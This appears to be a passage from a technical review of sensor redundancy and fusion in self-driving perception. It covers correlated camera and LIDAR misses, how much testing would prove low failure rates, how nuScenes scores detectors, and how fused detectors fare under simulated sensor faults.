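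Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far neural networks' errors coincide on simple image tasks. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks in a pair shared the same training images, architecture and method of setting starting weights. Across all eight combinations, the error correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74. Using different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. Using separate training images lowered the correlation most, from about 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters, but also made each network slightly less accurate.

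The next experiment penalised pairs of networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty brought the correlation on the letters down to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, mostly by causing each network to make more mistakes of its own, and the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%.

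In another experiment, closer to the situation in a car, Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks a flat image of a 3D handwritten digit from a different angle, as a toy version of using different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that saw the same image, but it would still limit the improvement from a second network to 4-fold.

Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these findings don't directly apply to sensors as physically different as cameras, LIDAR and radar. A photograph and a laser scan probably have less in common than two views of the same digit, which would make the correlation lower on the road. But fog, spray and half-hidden pedestrians, which are absent from the toy images, can make both sensors fail at once.

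### Measurements on real cameras and LIDAR

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a LIDAR-only version of TransFusion on real sensor data from the nuScenes validation drives, and recorded which of the two found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the LIDAR detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The paper doesn't report a correlation, but it can be calculated from these counts with a version of the formula that allows different miss rates for the two detectors. The last two columns of this table are calculated in that way.

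| Distance from the car | Camera misses | LIDAR misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

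Real camera and LIDAR detectors are therefore less correlated than Gottschalk's pairs of networks, but they are far from independent. The correlation is weakest close to the car, where a miss is most urgent. Adding the camera detector cuts the LIDAR detector's misses by two-thirds within 10 metres, but by only 6% beyond 50 metres. Distance is a common cause of misses because a far-off object gives the camera few pixels and the LIDAR few points.

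The sensors complement each other better on some objects than on others. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.49 for cars and 0.31 for pedestrians. The camera was the only sensor to detect 13.7% of pedestrians and 16.8% of traffic cones, but just 2.9% of trucks, which are large enough to reflect many laser pulses. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between pedestrians and cars with two weaker camera detectors and on two other datasets, though the percentages depend on the detectors.

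These miss rates are thousands of times higher than the 1 in 10,000 in the opening example, partly because the test is strict. A detection counts only if its box, seen from above, overlaps the true box enough. For a person half a metre across, a box about 30 centimetres out of place counts as a miss, although a car would still brake for that detection. The test also scores single moments, without tracking objects over time, and includes objects that pose no danger.

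The correlation for rare, dangerous misses could therefore be lower than 0.40, since the detectors were least correlated where they worked best. It could also be higher, because as developers fix the failures peculiar to one sensor, more of the remaining ones may have common causes. Cao and colleagues had no weather or lighting data for each object, so they couldn't estimate how much fog or darkness adds to the correlation. Even if the correlation for rare failures were as low as 0.16, the second detector would reduce them only about 6-fold.

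### How much driving would prove a low failure rate

Redundancy is also attractive because it promises to make a car's safety easier to prove. Without it, testers need a great deal of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a death, the probability of completing n miles is Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that the cars are better than this, n must be large enough that cars with reliability R would have had at most a 1 − C chance of getting that far:

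n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Americans die on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years, and a single death would mean driving further. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

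Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, defended the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven. He noted that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. A company that regularly updates its software doesn't meet that condition, so even Waymo's 200 million driverless miles don't all count as a test of the current version.

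Gottschalk and colleagues did a similar calculation for perception alone, counting labelled camera frames instead of miles. They started from German figures of one death per 250 million kilometres and assumed that one frame every ten metres is enough. In their best case, the car must be ten times safer than a human driver, and perception errors may cause at most half of the remaining deaths. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

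Two subsystems that fail independently would cut the number of test frames needed to 52.2 million, which is large but conceivable. Each subsystem could fail as often as the square root of the tolerated failure rate. With a correlation of just 0.01 between their failures, the number of frames rises to 36.9 billion, about 700 times as many.

Proving that the correlation between the detectors' misses is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. To show that the two detectors that each miss 1 object in 10,000 are independent, testers must show that the LIDAR detector misses no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the objects that the camera detector misses. At 95% confidence, that takes about 30,000 camera misses with no LIDAR miss among them. Since the camera detector misses only 1 object in 10,000, testers must collect about 300 million objects, about as many as they would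 need to test the combined system directly for a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same result from the margin of error of a measured correlation. Testing the detectors separately saves data only if people are willing to assume independence on other grounds.

### The case for separate subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli driver-assistance company, has made the best-known case for assuming that redundant sensing systems fail independently. Its paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) aims for no more than one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours, roughly what 3.3 million American cars drive in a year. The paper instead proposes building three subsystems separately, each using a different technology, and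 treating a situation as dangerous only if at least two of them detect danger.

With this vote, the car misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability p, and any two miss together with probability at most cp², the car's miss rate is at most 3cp², because there are three possible pairs. The same bound holds for "ghosts", dangers that aren't there, so the total rate of dangerous mistakes is at most 6cp². If the subsystems fail independently, c is 1, and each may make a dangerous mistake about once in 77,000 hours. Testers would then need data on the order of 100,000 hours for each subsystem instead of a billion.

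The weak point is the assumption that c is small. If two subsystems each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, they fail together with probability cp², where c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. If each makes one mistake in 77,000 hours, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 775, so the system could fail about 775 times as often as the target allows. The value of c is small only if the correlation is about as small as the failure rate.

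Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption with physics instead of measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can be fooled by irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras are affected by bad weather but not by metal objects. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LIDAR, but they argue that the camera would tend to miss objects and the LIDAR to report ghosts, so the two would rarely make the same kind of mistake. The argument is plausible for radar but weaker for LIDAR, because fog and rain also shorten a LIDAR's range, which causes misses. In the nuScenes data, the LIDAR detector missed most of the objects that the camera detector missed.

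Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose another way to handle fog. When visibility is poor, a subsystem can report that high speed is dangerous, so the car slows down and a sudden stop does less harm. This limits the damage from a common cause of failure without requiring independent sensors, but it works only if the subsystem can detect the poor visibility.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, describes a simpler arrangement with two channels. One uses only cameras, the other uses radar and LIDAR, and each must be able to drive the car safely alone. Weast counts only failures that would keep the car from following its safety rules, such as keeping a safe distance, so missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road doesn't count. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both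 fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times better than Weast's target of once in 10 million hours.

These are the same figures as in the opening example, so the formula applies directly. With a correlation of 0.01, both channels fail together about once in 990,000 hours, ten times as often as the target allows. Meeting the target requires a correlation below about 0.0009. Weast's calculation is cautious in one respect, because it counts two brief failures in the same hour as a joint failure even if they don't overlap. This makes little difference for a common cause such as fog, which would affect both channels at the same moment.

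Testing each channel separately is still worthwhile. Showing with 95% confidence that a channel fails no more than once per 10,000 hours on average takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. Such a test can't prove that the two channels rarely fail together, but it measures how reliable each one is alone and helps engineers find where it fails.

A deep fusion network has one output and therefore one failure rate, so there are no separate camera and LIDAR failure rates to multiply. Gottschalk and colleagues compared several ways of arranging sensors and networks, and concluded that engineers can test a single network that fuses all the sensors directly only in the way they would test a network with one sensor. In Weast's example, a single channel would have to demonstrate the full 100 million hours.

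Hiding one sensor's data during a test shows how a fused network performs when that sensor is missing, but not when it is faulty. Bad LIDAR data can make a fused network miss a pedestrian, whereas a separate camera detector would still report the pedestrian if the system accepts detections from either sensor.

Deep fusion may well fail less often than two separate detectors, because it can combine faint signals. But developers have to show this by testing the whole network, and can't infer it from the number of sensors. They can also run a separate camera-only detector alongside the fusion network as a check, but both would use the camera's data, so they would probably share more failures than detectors that use different sensors.

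### When the sensors disagree

So far we have assumed that the car brakes if either sensor detects an object. This reduces misses, but the car also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but the car then misses any object that either sensor misses. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1 in 10,000 real objects, reports an object in 1 in 10,000 cases where there is none, and makes errors independently of the others.

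| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

When the sensors' errors are correlated, the either-sensor rule prevents fewer misses but also adds fewer false alarms. If the correlation ρ is 0.6 for both misses and false alarms, the rule gives 0.6 misses and 1.4 false alarms per 10,000 cases.

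Musk's question about which sensor wins when they disagree concerns this trade-off. In the same August 2025 post, which Electrek reproduced, he wrote that LIDAR and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars for this reason. He also blamed contention for Waymo's cars being unable to drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By contrast, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before the level needed to drive without a person at the wheel, according to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »* (2026).

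Musk is right that a second sensor can make a car worse. A car passes far more empty road than real hazards, so even a low false-alarm rate can cause many needless stops. Weast plays this down, saying that unnecessary braking won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but he also notes that people often follow too closely. A crude radar that mistakes metal plates for obstacles could add more danger through false alarms than it removes by catching hazards the other sensor misses. This may have been true of Tesla's old radar, and it would fit what Musk wrote privately about high-resolution radar.

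But this argument applies only to a poor second sensor or a poor braking rule. Suppose that a camera system misses 100 dangerous objects over a million hours. If a LIDAR detector misses objects at the same rate, and its misses correlate with the camera's at 0.16, as found at close range, it catches 84 of those 100. If a false alarm is a tenth as likely as a miss to cause a crash, the LIDAR makes the car safer unless it adds more than 840 false alarms, or about one every 1,200 hours. These figures are only illustrative, but the same calculation with real ones would show whether adding LIDAR makes a car safer.

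The ambiguity exists even without LIDAR. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the LIDAR detects her, removing the LIDAR ends the disagreement, but the car still misses her. With both sensors, the car can do more than trust one or the other when they disagree. It can slow down while it collects more data, or use a third sensor to break the tie, as in Mobileye's vote. A deep fusion network doesn't have to choose between the sensors, although it can weight them wrongly.

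Cao and colleagues found that the camera and LIDAR detectors disagreed on 31% of the real objects in nuScenes, and that the LIDAR detector had found the object in 72% of those disagreements. This supports keeping the LIDAR, but they counted only real objects, so their data don't show how often the LIDAR detector reported something that wasn't there.

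## What fusion adds in accuracy on standard benchmarks

Most published evidence that fusion improves detection comes from benchmark scores on labelled recordings. False alarms also affect these scores, whereas Cao and colleagues counted only real objects.

### The recordings

Researchers mostly use three public datasets. KITTI has 7,481 labelled samples for training and 7,518 for testing. The Waymo Open Dataset includes labels for objects up to 75 metres from the car. nuScenes, the usual choice for research on fusion, contains recordings of short drives in Boston and Singapore, with the objects around the car labelled at half-second intervals. Its detection test covers ten classes, including cars, pedestrians, bicycles and traffic cones.

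Researchers train detectors on 700 of the nuScenes drives and compare designs on another 150, the validation set. The organisers withhold the labels for the last 150, the test set, and score the detections that researchers submit. A detector's scores on the two sets can differ by a point or two, so only scores from the same set are strictly comparable. BEVFusion, for example, has an mAP of 68.5 on the validation set and 70.2 on the test set.

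### How a list of boxes becomes a score

The first step is to match the detected boxes to the labelled ones. KITTI requires their overlap, which is the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover, to be at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. As in Cao and colleagues' test, this is hardest to achieve for small objects. An average pedestrian's box fails if it is more than about 24 centimetres too far forward.

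nuScenes uses the distance on the ground between the centres of the two boxes instead. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, set out the rules. The centres must lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of each other, and the software calculates a separate score for each limit. Vehicles count up to 50 metres from the car, pedestrians and two-wheelers up to 40, and cones and barriers up to 30. Objects that returned no LIDAR or radar signal don't count at all.

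Suppose a detector reports ten pedestrians in a recording that contains six. The table lists the detections in order of confidence. Precision is the share of detections so far that match a real pedestrian, and recall is the share of the six pedestrians found so far.

| Confidence | Real pedestrian? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 17% |
| 0.91 | yes | 100% | 33% |
| 0.84 | no | 67% | 33% |
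| 0.77 | yes | 75% | 50% |
| 0.62 | yes | 80% | 67% |
| 0.48 | no | 67% | 67% |
| 0.33 | no | 57% | 67% |
| 0.21 | yes | 62.5% | 83% |
| 0.12 | no | 56% | 83% |
| 0.08 | no | 50% | 83% |

Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at which the detector finds each pedestrian, with a zero for the one it never finds:

(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.625 + 0) / 6 = 0.696, or 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100

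The official nuScenes software smooths the precision values and leaves out results where precision or recall is below 10%, so it would give a somewhat different figure.

Suppose that the fifth box is 70 centimetres from the real pedestrian. It counts as correct at the limits of 1, 2 and 4 metres but as a false alarm at 0.5 metres, where AP drops to 54.2. The detector's AP for pedestrians is the average over the four limits, 65.7. mAP is the mean of the AP values for all ten classes, so trailers count as much as pedestrians.

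The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also includes five average errors in the matched boxes: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. With mAP written as a fraction,

NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The fused detector in *CrossRay3D* (2025) has an mAP of 0.718 and errors of 0.278, 0.236, 0.291, 0.259 and 0.123. Its NDS is therefore (3.590 + 3.813) / 10 = 0.740, or 74.0.

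### The same design with one sensor or two

The best comparisons keep the network design the same and change only the sensors. *CrossRay3D* gives test-set results for one design in three versions:

| Input | mAP | NDS | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 44.9 | 51.5 | 55 cm | 0.79 m/s |
| LIDAR only | 66.7 | 71.4 | 29 cm | 0.23 m/s |
| Both | 71.8 | 74.0 | 28 cm | 0.26 m/s |

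Adding LIDAR to the camera-only version raises mAP by 26.9 points, while adding cameras to the LIDAR-only version raises it by 5.1. The comparison favours LIDAR because its input combines the current scan with the previous nine, covering almost half a second, while the camera-only version uses images from a single moment. Speed is hard to estimate from such images, which explains much of the camera-only version's large speed error.

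In 2022, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* noted that adding camera images to TransFusion improved its NDS by only about 1.5, a much smaller gain. On the test set, the images helped TransFusion find and classify objects, raising its mAP from 65.5 to 68.9. That alone would have raised NDS by 1.7, but the errors in position, size, heading and speed all grew slightly, which reduced the gain by 0.2.

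Yu and colleagues' possible explanations were that the networks made poor use of the images or that the images held less extra information than people assumed. Poor use is probably the larger factor. TransFusion takes its candidates mainly from the LIDAR data, and in Cao and colleagues' test, 8.6% of all labelled objects were found only by the camera detector.

Images may add less when the LIDAR is better. In Yu and colleagues' tests, TransFusion, which fuses camera and LIDAR data, beat the LIDAR-only detector CenterPoint by 10.1 mAP on nuScenes but by only 0.7 on Waymo's data. The two networks also differ in ways other than their sensors, but a likely reason for the smaller gain on Waymo's data is that Waymo's main LIDAR has 64 beams, while the one used for nuScenes has 32. Gains measured on nuScenes may therefore overstate what cameras add to a robotaxi with several good LIDARs.

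Deniz and Koçyiğit tested how much LIDAR distances improve detection. They used a segmentation network to outline and name objects in camera images, and changed only the source of the distances. The system scored 18.3 mAP with distances estimated from the images and 29.8 with distances from LIDAR. Both scores are low because no part of the system had been trained on nuScenes. The network outlined and correctly named 84% of the objects in range, so the cameras' main handicap was in locating objects rather than recognizing them.

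### How far camera-only detectors have caught up

Camera-only detectors have improved the most since 2022. The table shows strong test-set mAP results from the comparisons in *CrossRay3D*, in *Bridging Perspectives* (2025), which introduced the camera-only DualViewDistill, and in Narayanan and colleagues' paper on their detector, MambaFusion.

| Period | Cameras only | LIDAR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
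| 2022 | 44.1 (PETR) | 65.5 (TransFusion without images) | 70.2 (BEVFusion) |
| 2023–2024 | 63.5 (Far3D) | 64.5 (VoxelNeXt) | 74.5 (MV2DFusion) |
| 2025–2026 | 62.1 (DualViewDistill) | 66.7 (CrossRay3D) | 74.7 (MambaFusion) |

The gap between camera-only and fused detectors shrank from about 26 mAP points to 11 and has hardly changed since. The earlier figure slightly overstates fusion's advantage because PETR, the camera-only detector in that comparison, used images from only one moment.

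In October, *Foundation4D* (2026) reported 60.9 mAP on the validation set with cameras alone, 14 points below MambaFusion's 74.9 on the same drives. In August, *GhostPoint* (2026) reported 67.5 on nuScenes with LIDAR alone.

The best camera-only detectors have nearly caught up with LIDAR-only ones in mAP, but they place their boxes less accurately. The average position error is 43 centimetres for Far3D and 36 for DualViewDistill, compared with 29 for CrossRay3D's LIDAR-only version.

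The improvement comes partly from combining successive images and partly from larger image networks. StreamPETR, a camera-only detector from 2023, scored 55.0 on the test set with a mid-sized image network and 62.0 with a large one. The network's earlier training matters as well as its size. In *Foundation4D*'s comparison, a detector with a large general-purpose image network scored 49.9, while two with networks of the same size that had first learned 3D geometry scored over 56. Some camera-only detectors also learn from LIDAR. DualViewDistill learned depth from laser measurements but needs only cameras once trained.

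Among fused detectors, MambaFusion's lead of 0.2 mAP over MV2DFusion is too small to mean much. *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports that three training runs of one camera-only network, differing only in their random starting point, ranged from 45.7 to 46.0 mAP. MambaFusion's reported NDS is 77.2, but the official formula gives 76.3 from its published mAP and errors, which would put it just behind MV2DFusion's 76.7. MV2DFusion, which *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) also ranks among the best fused detectors, first finds candidates with a separate detector for each sensor and then refines them together. Combining the outputs of several models in an ensemble raises MV2DFusion's mAP to 77.9 but needs more computing.

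The gap between camera-only and fused detectors looks different on other datasets. On Waymo's data, researchers usually score camera-only detectors with a version of AP that tolerates errors in distance. *CAM3DNet* reaches 57.6 on this measure but 41.3 on a version that penalises those errors, and neither figure is comparable with an ordinary LIDAR score. Argoverse 2 has 26 classes and covers distances up to 150 metres. The best camera-only result listed there is 26.6, against 42.4 for the fused detector in *CrossRay3D*. The camera-only score is about 63% of the fused one, compared with about 85% on nuScenes, although the camera-only detectors in this comparison had mid-sized image networks.

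### Where cameras help most

*SparseVoxFormer* (2025) describes the usual expectation that cameras matter more at long range, where laser points are scarce. Ji and colleagues compared the LIDAR-only version of TransFusion with BEVFusion at different distances on the nuScenes validation set:

| Distance from the car | LIDAR only (mAP) | Fused (mAP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 77.5 | 79.4 | 1.9 |
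| 20–30 m | 60.9 | 64.9 | 4.0 |
| Over 30 m | 30.5 | 34.1 | 3.6 |

The gain is smallest close to the car, where LIDAR alone does well. The scores beyond 30 metres are misleadingly low because nuScenes doesn't count cones and barriers at that distance, so both detectors get a zero for these two classes. Without them, LIDAR alone scores 38.2 and fusion scores 42.6, a gain of 4.4.

Ji and colleagues report a much higher score beyond 30 metres, 47.5, for their own network, DepthFusion. That score includes 23.5 for cones and 39.6 for barriers, which isn't possible under the official rules, so they probably scored DepthFusion differently from the other two networks.

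Pedestrians account for much of the long-range gain. Beyond 30 metres, BEVFusion raises their AP from 37.4 to 53.9. Since nuScenes stops counting pedestrians at 40 metres, this gain covers only pedestrians 30 to 40 metres away. That range matters for braking because a car travelling at 70 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop.

Fusion improves the detection of cyclists far less. AP for bicycles in the same band rises from 22.7 to 24.5, and for motorcycles from 35.3 to 39.3. A cyclist at that distance should be clearly visible in a good image, so the low bicycle score may be due more to the network and the scarcity of bicycles in the training data than to the camera. Cars gain 1.7 points and trucks 6.7.

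The object classes rank differently on KITTI. DepthFusion, which also uses both sensors on this benchmark, averages 91.0 for cars, 78.7 for cyclists and 68.9 for pedestrians, partly because the overlap rule is so strict for small boxes. CLOCs, an older late-fusion system, scores 56.4 for pedestrians.

There is less evidence on the effects of weather and light. Liu and colleagues found that BEVFusion's advantage over CenterPoint was larger in rain than in dry weather, which is consistent with wet surfaces reflecting less of a laser pulse back to the sensor. But Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that most training and testing takes place in good weather with clear visibility. Overall scores are therefore a poor measure of performance in darkness or rain, where a second sensor might matter most.

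### Why mAP is not a failure rate

A car uses only the detections above its confidence threshold, but AP combines results across all thresholds. In the example with ten detections, a car with a threshold of 0.5 uses only the first five, so it finds four of the six pedestrians and gets one false alarm. Deleting the other five detections would reduce AP from 69.6 to 59.2 but wouldn't change what the car does.

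When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their system's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes on the validation set rose from 143,012 to 277,291. The set has only 121,861 objects that count toward the score, and each can match only one box, so more than half of the boxes at the lower threshold must have been false alarms. mAP still rose by 3.1, and AP for pedestrians by 6.7, because extra false alarms don't lower AP if their confidence is lower than that of every correct detection.

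A higher mAP doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses. In another experiment, Deniz and Koçyiğit used camera images only to check the boxes from CenterPoint. They multiplied a box's confidence by 0.85 if the images showed an object of a different class in the same place, and by 0.6 if the images showed no object there. They didn't add or move any boxes, yet mAP rose from 59.6 to 63.0, nearly half the gain of MVP, a detector that learned to fuse the two sensors and scored 67.0. The whole gain came from ranking real objects above false detections. Because the rule only lowers confidence, it can remove detections at a fixed threshold but never add any, so it could reduce misses only if developers also lowered the threshold.

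Most labelled objects pose no danger, and *SToRe3D* (2026) separately scores the road users that matter to the car's plans, as discussed further in the section on braking. But nuScenes doesn't score pedestrians beyond 40 metres, although a car braking from 80 km/h needs about 41 metres to stop. It also doesn't score a black car in the rain if neither the LIDAR nor the radar receives a signal from it, which is when a camera would be most useful. Police cars aren't among its ten classes, so a correct box around one counts as a false alarm.

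The benchmark also scores each labelled moment separately. Suppose ten pedestrians each appear in ten moments, and a detector misses 10 of the 100 appearances. Its recall is 90% whether it misses each pedestrian once or the same pedestrian all ten times. Tracking can fill in most of the gaps in the first case, but in the second the car never detects that pedestrian.

The validation set's 150 drives also last only 50 minutes in total, far too little to measure the rate of rare failures. The drives come from two cities, and according to *Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception* (2026), the cars passed through many places more than once. A network may therefore do better in these cities than in one it has never seen. The sensors were also in better condition than many will be on the road. Yu and colleagues note that the recordings come from expensive vehicles built for collecting data. The next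 section covers what happens when the sensors or their data are worse.

Recall at the threshold a car uses would be much closer to a failure rate, because it gives the share of objects that the car would find. Papers that use the nuScenes tracking test already report something similar, the recall at the threshold that gives the best tracking score for each class. In *Bridging Perspectives*, two camera-only networks, DualViewDistill and Sparse4Dv3, have recalls of 67.6% and 65.8% when both use the same image network. Yet DualViewDistill's mAP is slightly lower, at 53.2 against 53.7, so choosing by mAP would favour the network that misses more objects.

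Papers on fused detectors rarely report recall at a chosen threshold. In their main nuScenes comparisons, Ji and colleagues, Narayanan and colleagues and *CrossRay3D* report mAP, NDS and in some cases box errors instead. A fair test would set the thresholds of a LIDAR-only detector and a fused one so that both produced the same number of false alarms per hour, then count the pedestrians and cyclists that each missed for several moments in a row while the car still had room to stop.

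## What happens when sensor data are missing, degraded or tampered with

A high score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will work when a camera is muddy or a LIDAR has stopped sending data. Real faults are too rare to collect in large numbers, so researchers damage the sensor data in an existing dataset, leave the labels unchanged and score the detector again.

### Seven faults and a rule for judging them

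*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) introduced an approach that later studies followed. Yu and colleagues, some of whom worked at Alibaba's self-driving lab, listed seven faults they knew from real vehicles and simulated each one on the nuScenes and Waymo datasets. The table gives mAP on nuScenes for two single-sensor detectors and two that fuse camera and LIDAR data.

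| Fault | Simulation | DETR3D (cameras only) | CenterPoint (LIDAR only) | MVX-Net (fused) | TransFusion (fused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.9 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 66.9 |
| Narrow LIDAR view | Only 120 degrees of the scan left | – | 15.6 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| LIDAR misses objects | Each object has an even chance of losing all its points | – | 28.4 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| LIDAR data stuck | Half the scans repeat the one before | – | 26.1 | 35.2 | 33.4 |
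| Camera data stuck | Half the images repeat the one before | 17.3 | – | 48.3 | 65.9 |
| Cameras missing | Only the front camera left | 3.3 | – | 17.5 | 64.4 |
| Dirty lenses | Mud spots pasted onto the images | 14.3 | – | 45.5 | 65.5 |
| Cameras out of line | Random rotation of up to 5 degrees | 24.2 | – | 50.8 | 66.5 |

The most extreme version of the narrow view left no LIDAR points. Every fused network scored 0 on both datasets, although all the cameras were working and DETR3D scored 34.9 with cameras alone. TransFusion finds its candidate objects in the LIDAR data, so it had no candidates to match with the images.

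These networks fail a standard proposed by Yu and colleagues, that a fused detector that loses one sensor should never do worse than a detector that uses only the surviving one. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers who can't meet this standard run two separate networks and merge their bounding boxes.

With half of each LIDAR scan and all six cameras, TransFusion scored 29.3, less than DETR3D scored using cameras alone. When each object had a 50% chance of losing its LIDAR points, TransFusion's score fell by almost exactly half, so the cameras recovered very few of the objects missing from the LIDAR data.

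Losing cameras affects the networks differently. With only the front camera, TransFusion still scored 64.4, mainly because it makes little use of images. MVX-Net fell to 17.5, far below the LIDAR-only detector's 56.8, even though its LIDAR data were intact. On Waymo's data, which has denser laser scans, the same fault lowered MVX-Net's score by only 5.4 points. Because the effect varies so much between datasets, these results are a poor basis for predicting how another car would perform.

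Yu and colleagues tried retraining MVX-Net on damaged data. Its average score across the faults rose from 38.4 to 40.9, but its score on undamaged data fell by 1.6 points. The whole gain came from the camera faults. On the LIDAR faults, its score fell from 26.4 to 24.6.

These scores describe how bad a fault is while it lasts. Yu and colleagues applied each fault to the whole dataset, and they note that such faults are rare on the road. Their effect on a car's failure rate depends on how often they occur. Suppose a detector normally misses one dangerous object in 10,000 and misses every object while its LIDAR is out. If the car kept driving, a one-second outage about every three hours would double the detector's overall miss rate.

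### Ten corruptions and five networks

In 2024, Beemelmanns and colleagues tested newer networks on a wider set of corruptions called MultiCorrupt. Of its ten corruptions, three affect only the cameras (darkness, overexposure and missing images), two affect only the LIDAR (fewer points and fewer beams), and five affect both (fog, snow, motion blur, and misalignment in space and in time). Each has three levels of severity. For example, the simulated fog cuts visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, and the beam test leaves 16, 8 or 4 of the LIDAR's 32 beams.

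Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the share of its normal NDS that each network kept, averaged over the severities:

| Network | All ten corruptions | Fewer beams | Missing images | Fog | Misalignment in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 86.5% | 78.6% | 97.4% | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| SparseFusion | 83.4% | 68.9% | 95.4% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| BEVFusion | 83.0% | 67.6% | 97.4% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| TransFusion | 82.4% | 63.3% | 98.5% | 75.4% | 68.5% |
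| DeepInteraction | 79.5% | 65.5% | 84.2% | 58.3% | 73.1% |

CMT did best of the five networks tested. Beemelmanns and colleagues credit its design, which keeps the two sensors' tokens separate, and its training, which sometimes hid one sensor's data. They caution that this kind of training needs more study on other networks. The other four networks weren't trained this way, so the test doesn't show how much of CMT's advantage came from the training and how much from the design.

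SparseFusion came second, but BEVFusion and TransFusion were within one percentage point of it, so the test is weak evidence that SparseFusion's parallel branches help. Of the five models, TransFusion had the smallest drop in performance when images were missing and the largest when the LIDAR lost beams, which its average doesn't show.

DeepInteraction came last. It lets the camera and LIDAR features modify each other early and on equal terms, so noise from either sensor can spread into the other's features. That would explain why its performance collapsed in fog, which affects both sensors.

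NDS understates all these losses because half of the score grades only the boxes that match a real object. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which the LIDAR lost at least three-quarters of its beams. SparseFusion kept 32% of its NDS but only 7% of its mAP, which fell from 70.5 to 5.2. A car relying on it would have had almost no usable object detection, even though all six cameras were working.

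### Which sensor is out of line

Two benchmarks seem to contradict each other on how much misalignment affects TransFusion. When Yu and colleagues rotated the cameras by up to 5 degrees, it lost 0.4 mAP. In MultiCorrupt, it lost almost a third of its NDS when rotations of 1 to 3 degrees were applied to only 20% to 60% of the data.

Beemelmanns and colleagues probably rotated the point cloud, since they list spatial misalignment among the disturbances to the LIDAR data. Rotating the point cloud leaves the labels where they were, so a box that a network places correctly around a rotated object is scored as being in the wrong place. At 40 metres, a rotation of 3 degrees moves a box 2.1 metres, which is too far to count as a match under three of the four distance limits in nuScenes, so even a perfect detector would lose many points of mean average precision (mAP). Dong and colleagues also treated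 miscalibration as a LIDAR fault, and a misalignment of 2 degrees and 20 centimetres lowered the mAP of six fused networks by 17 to 24 points.

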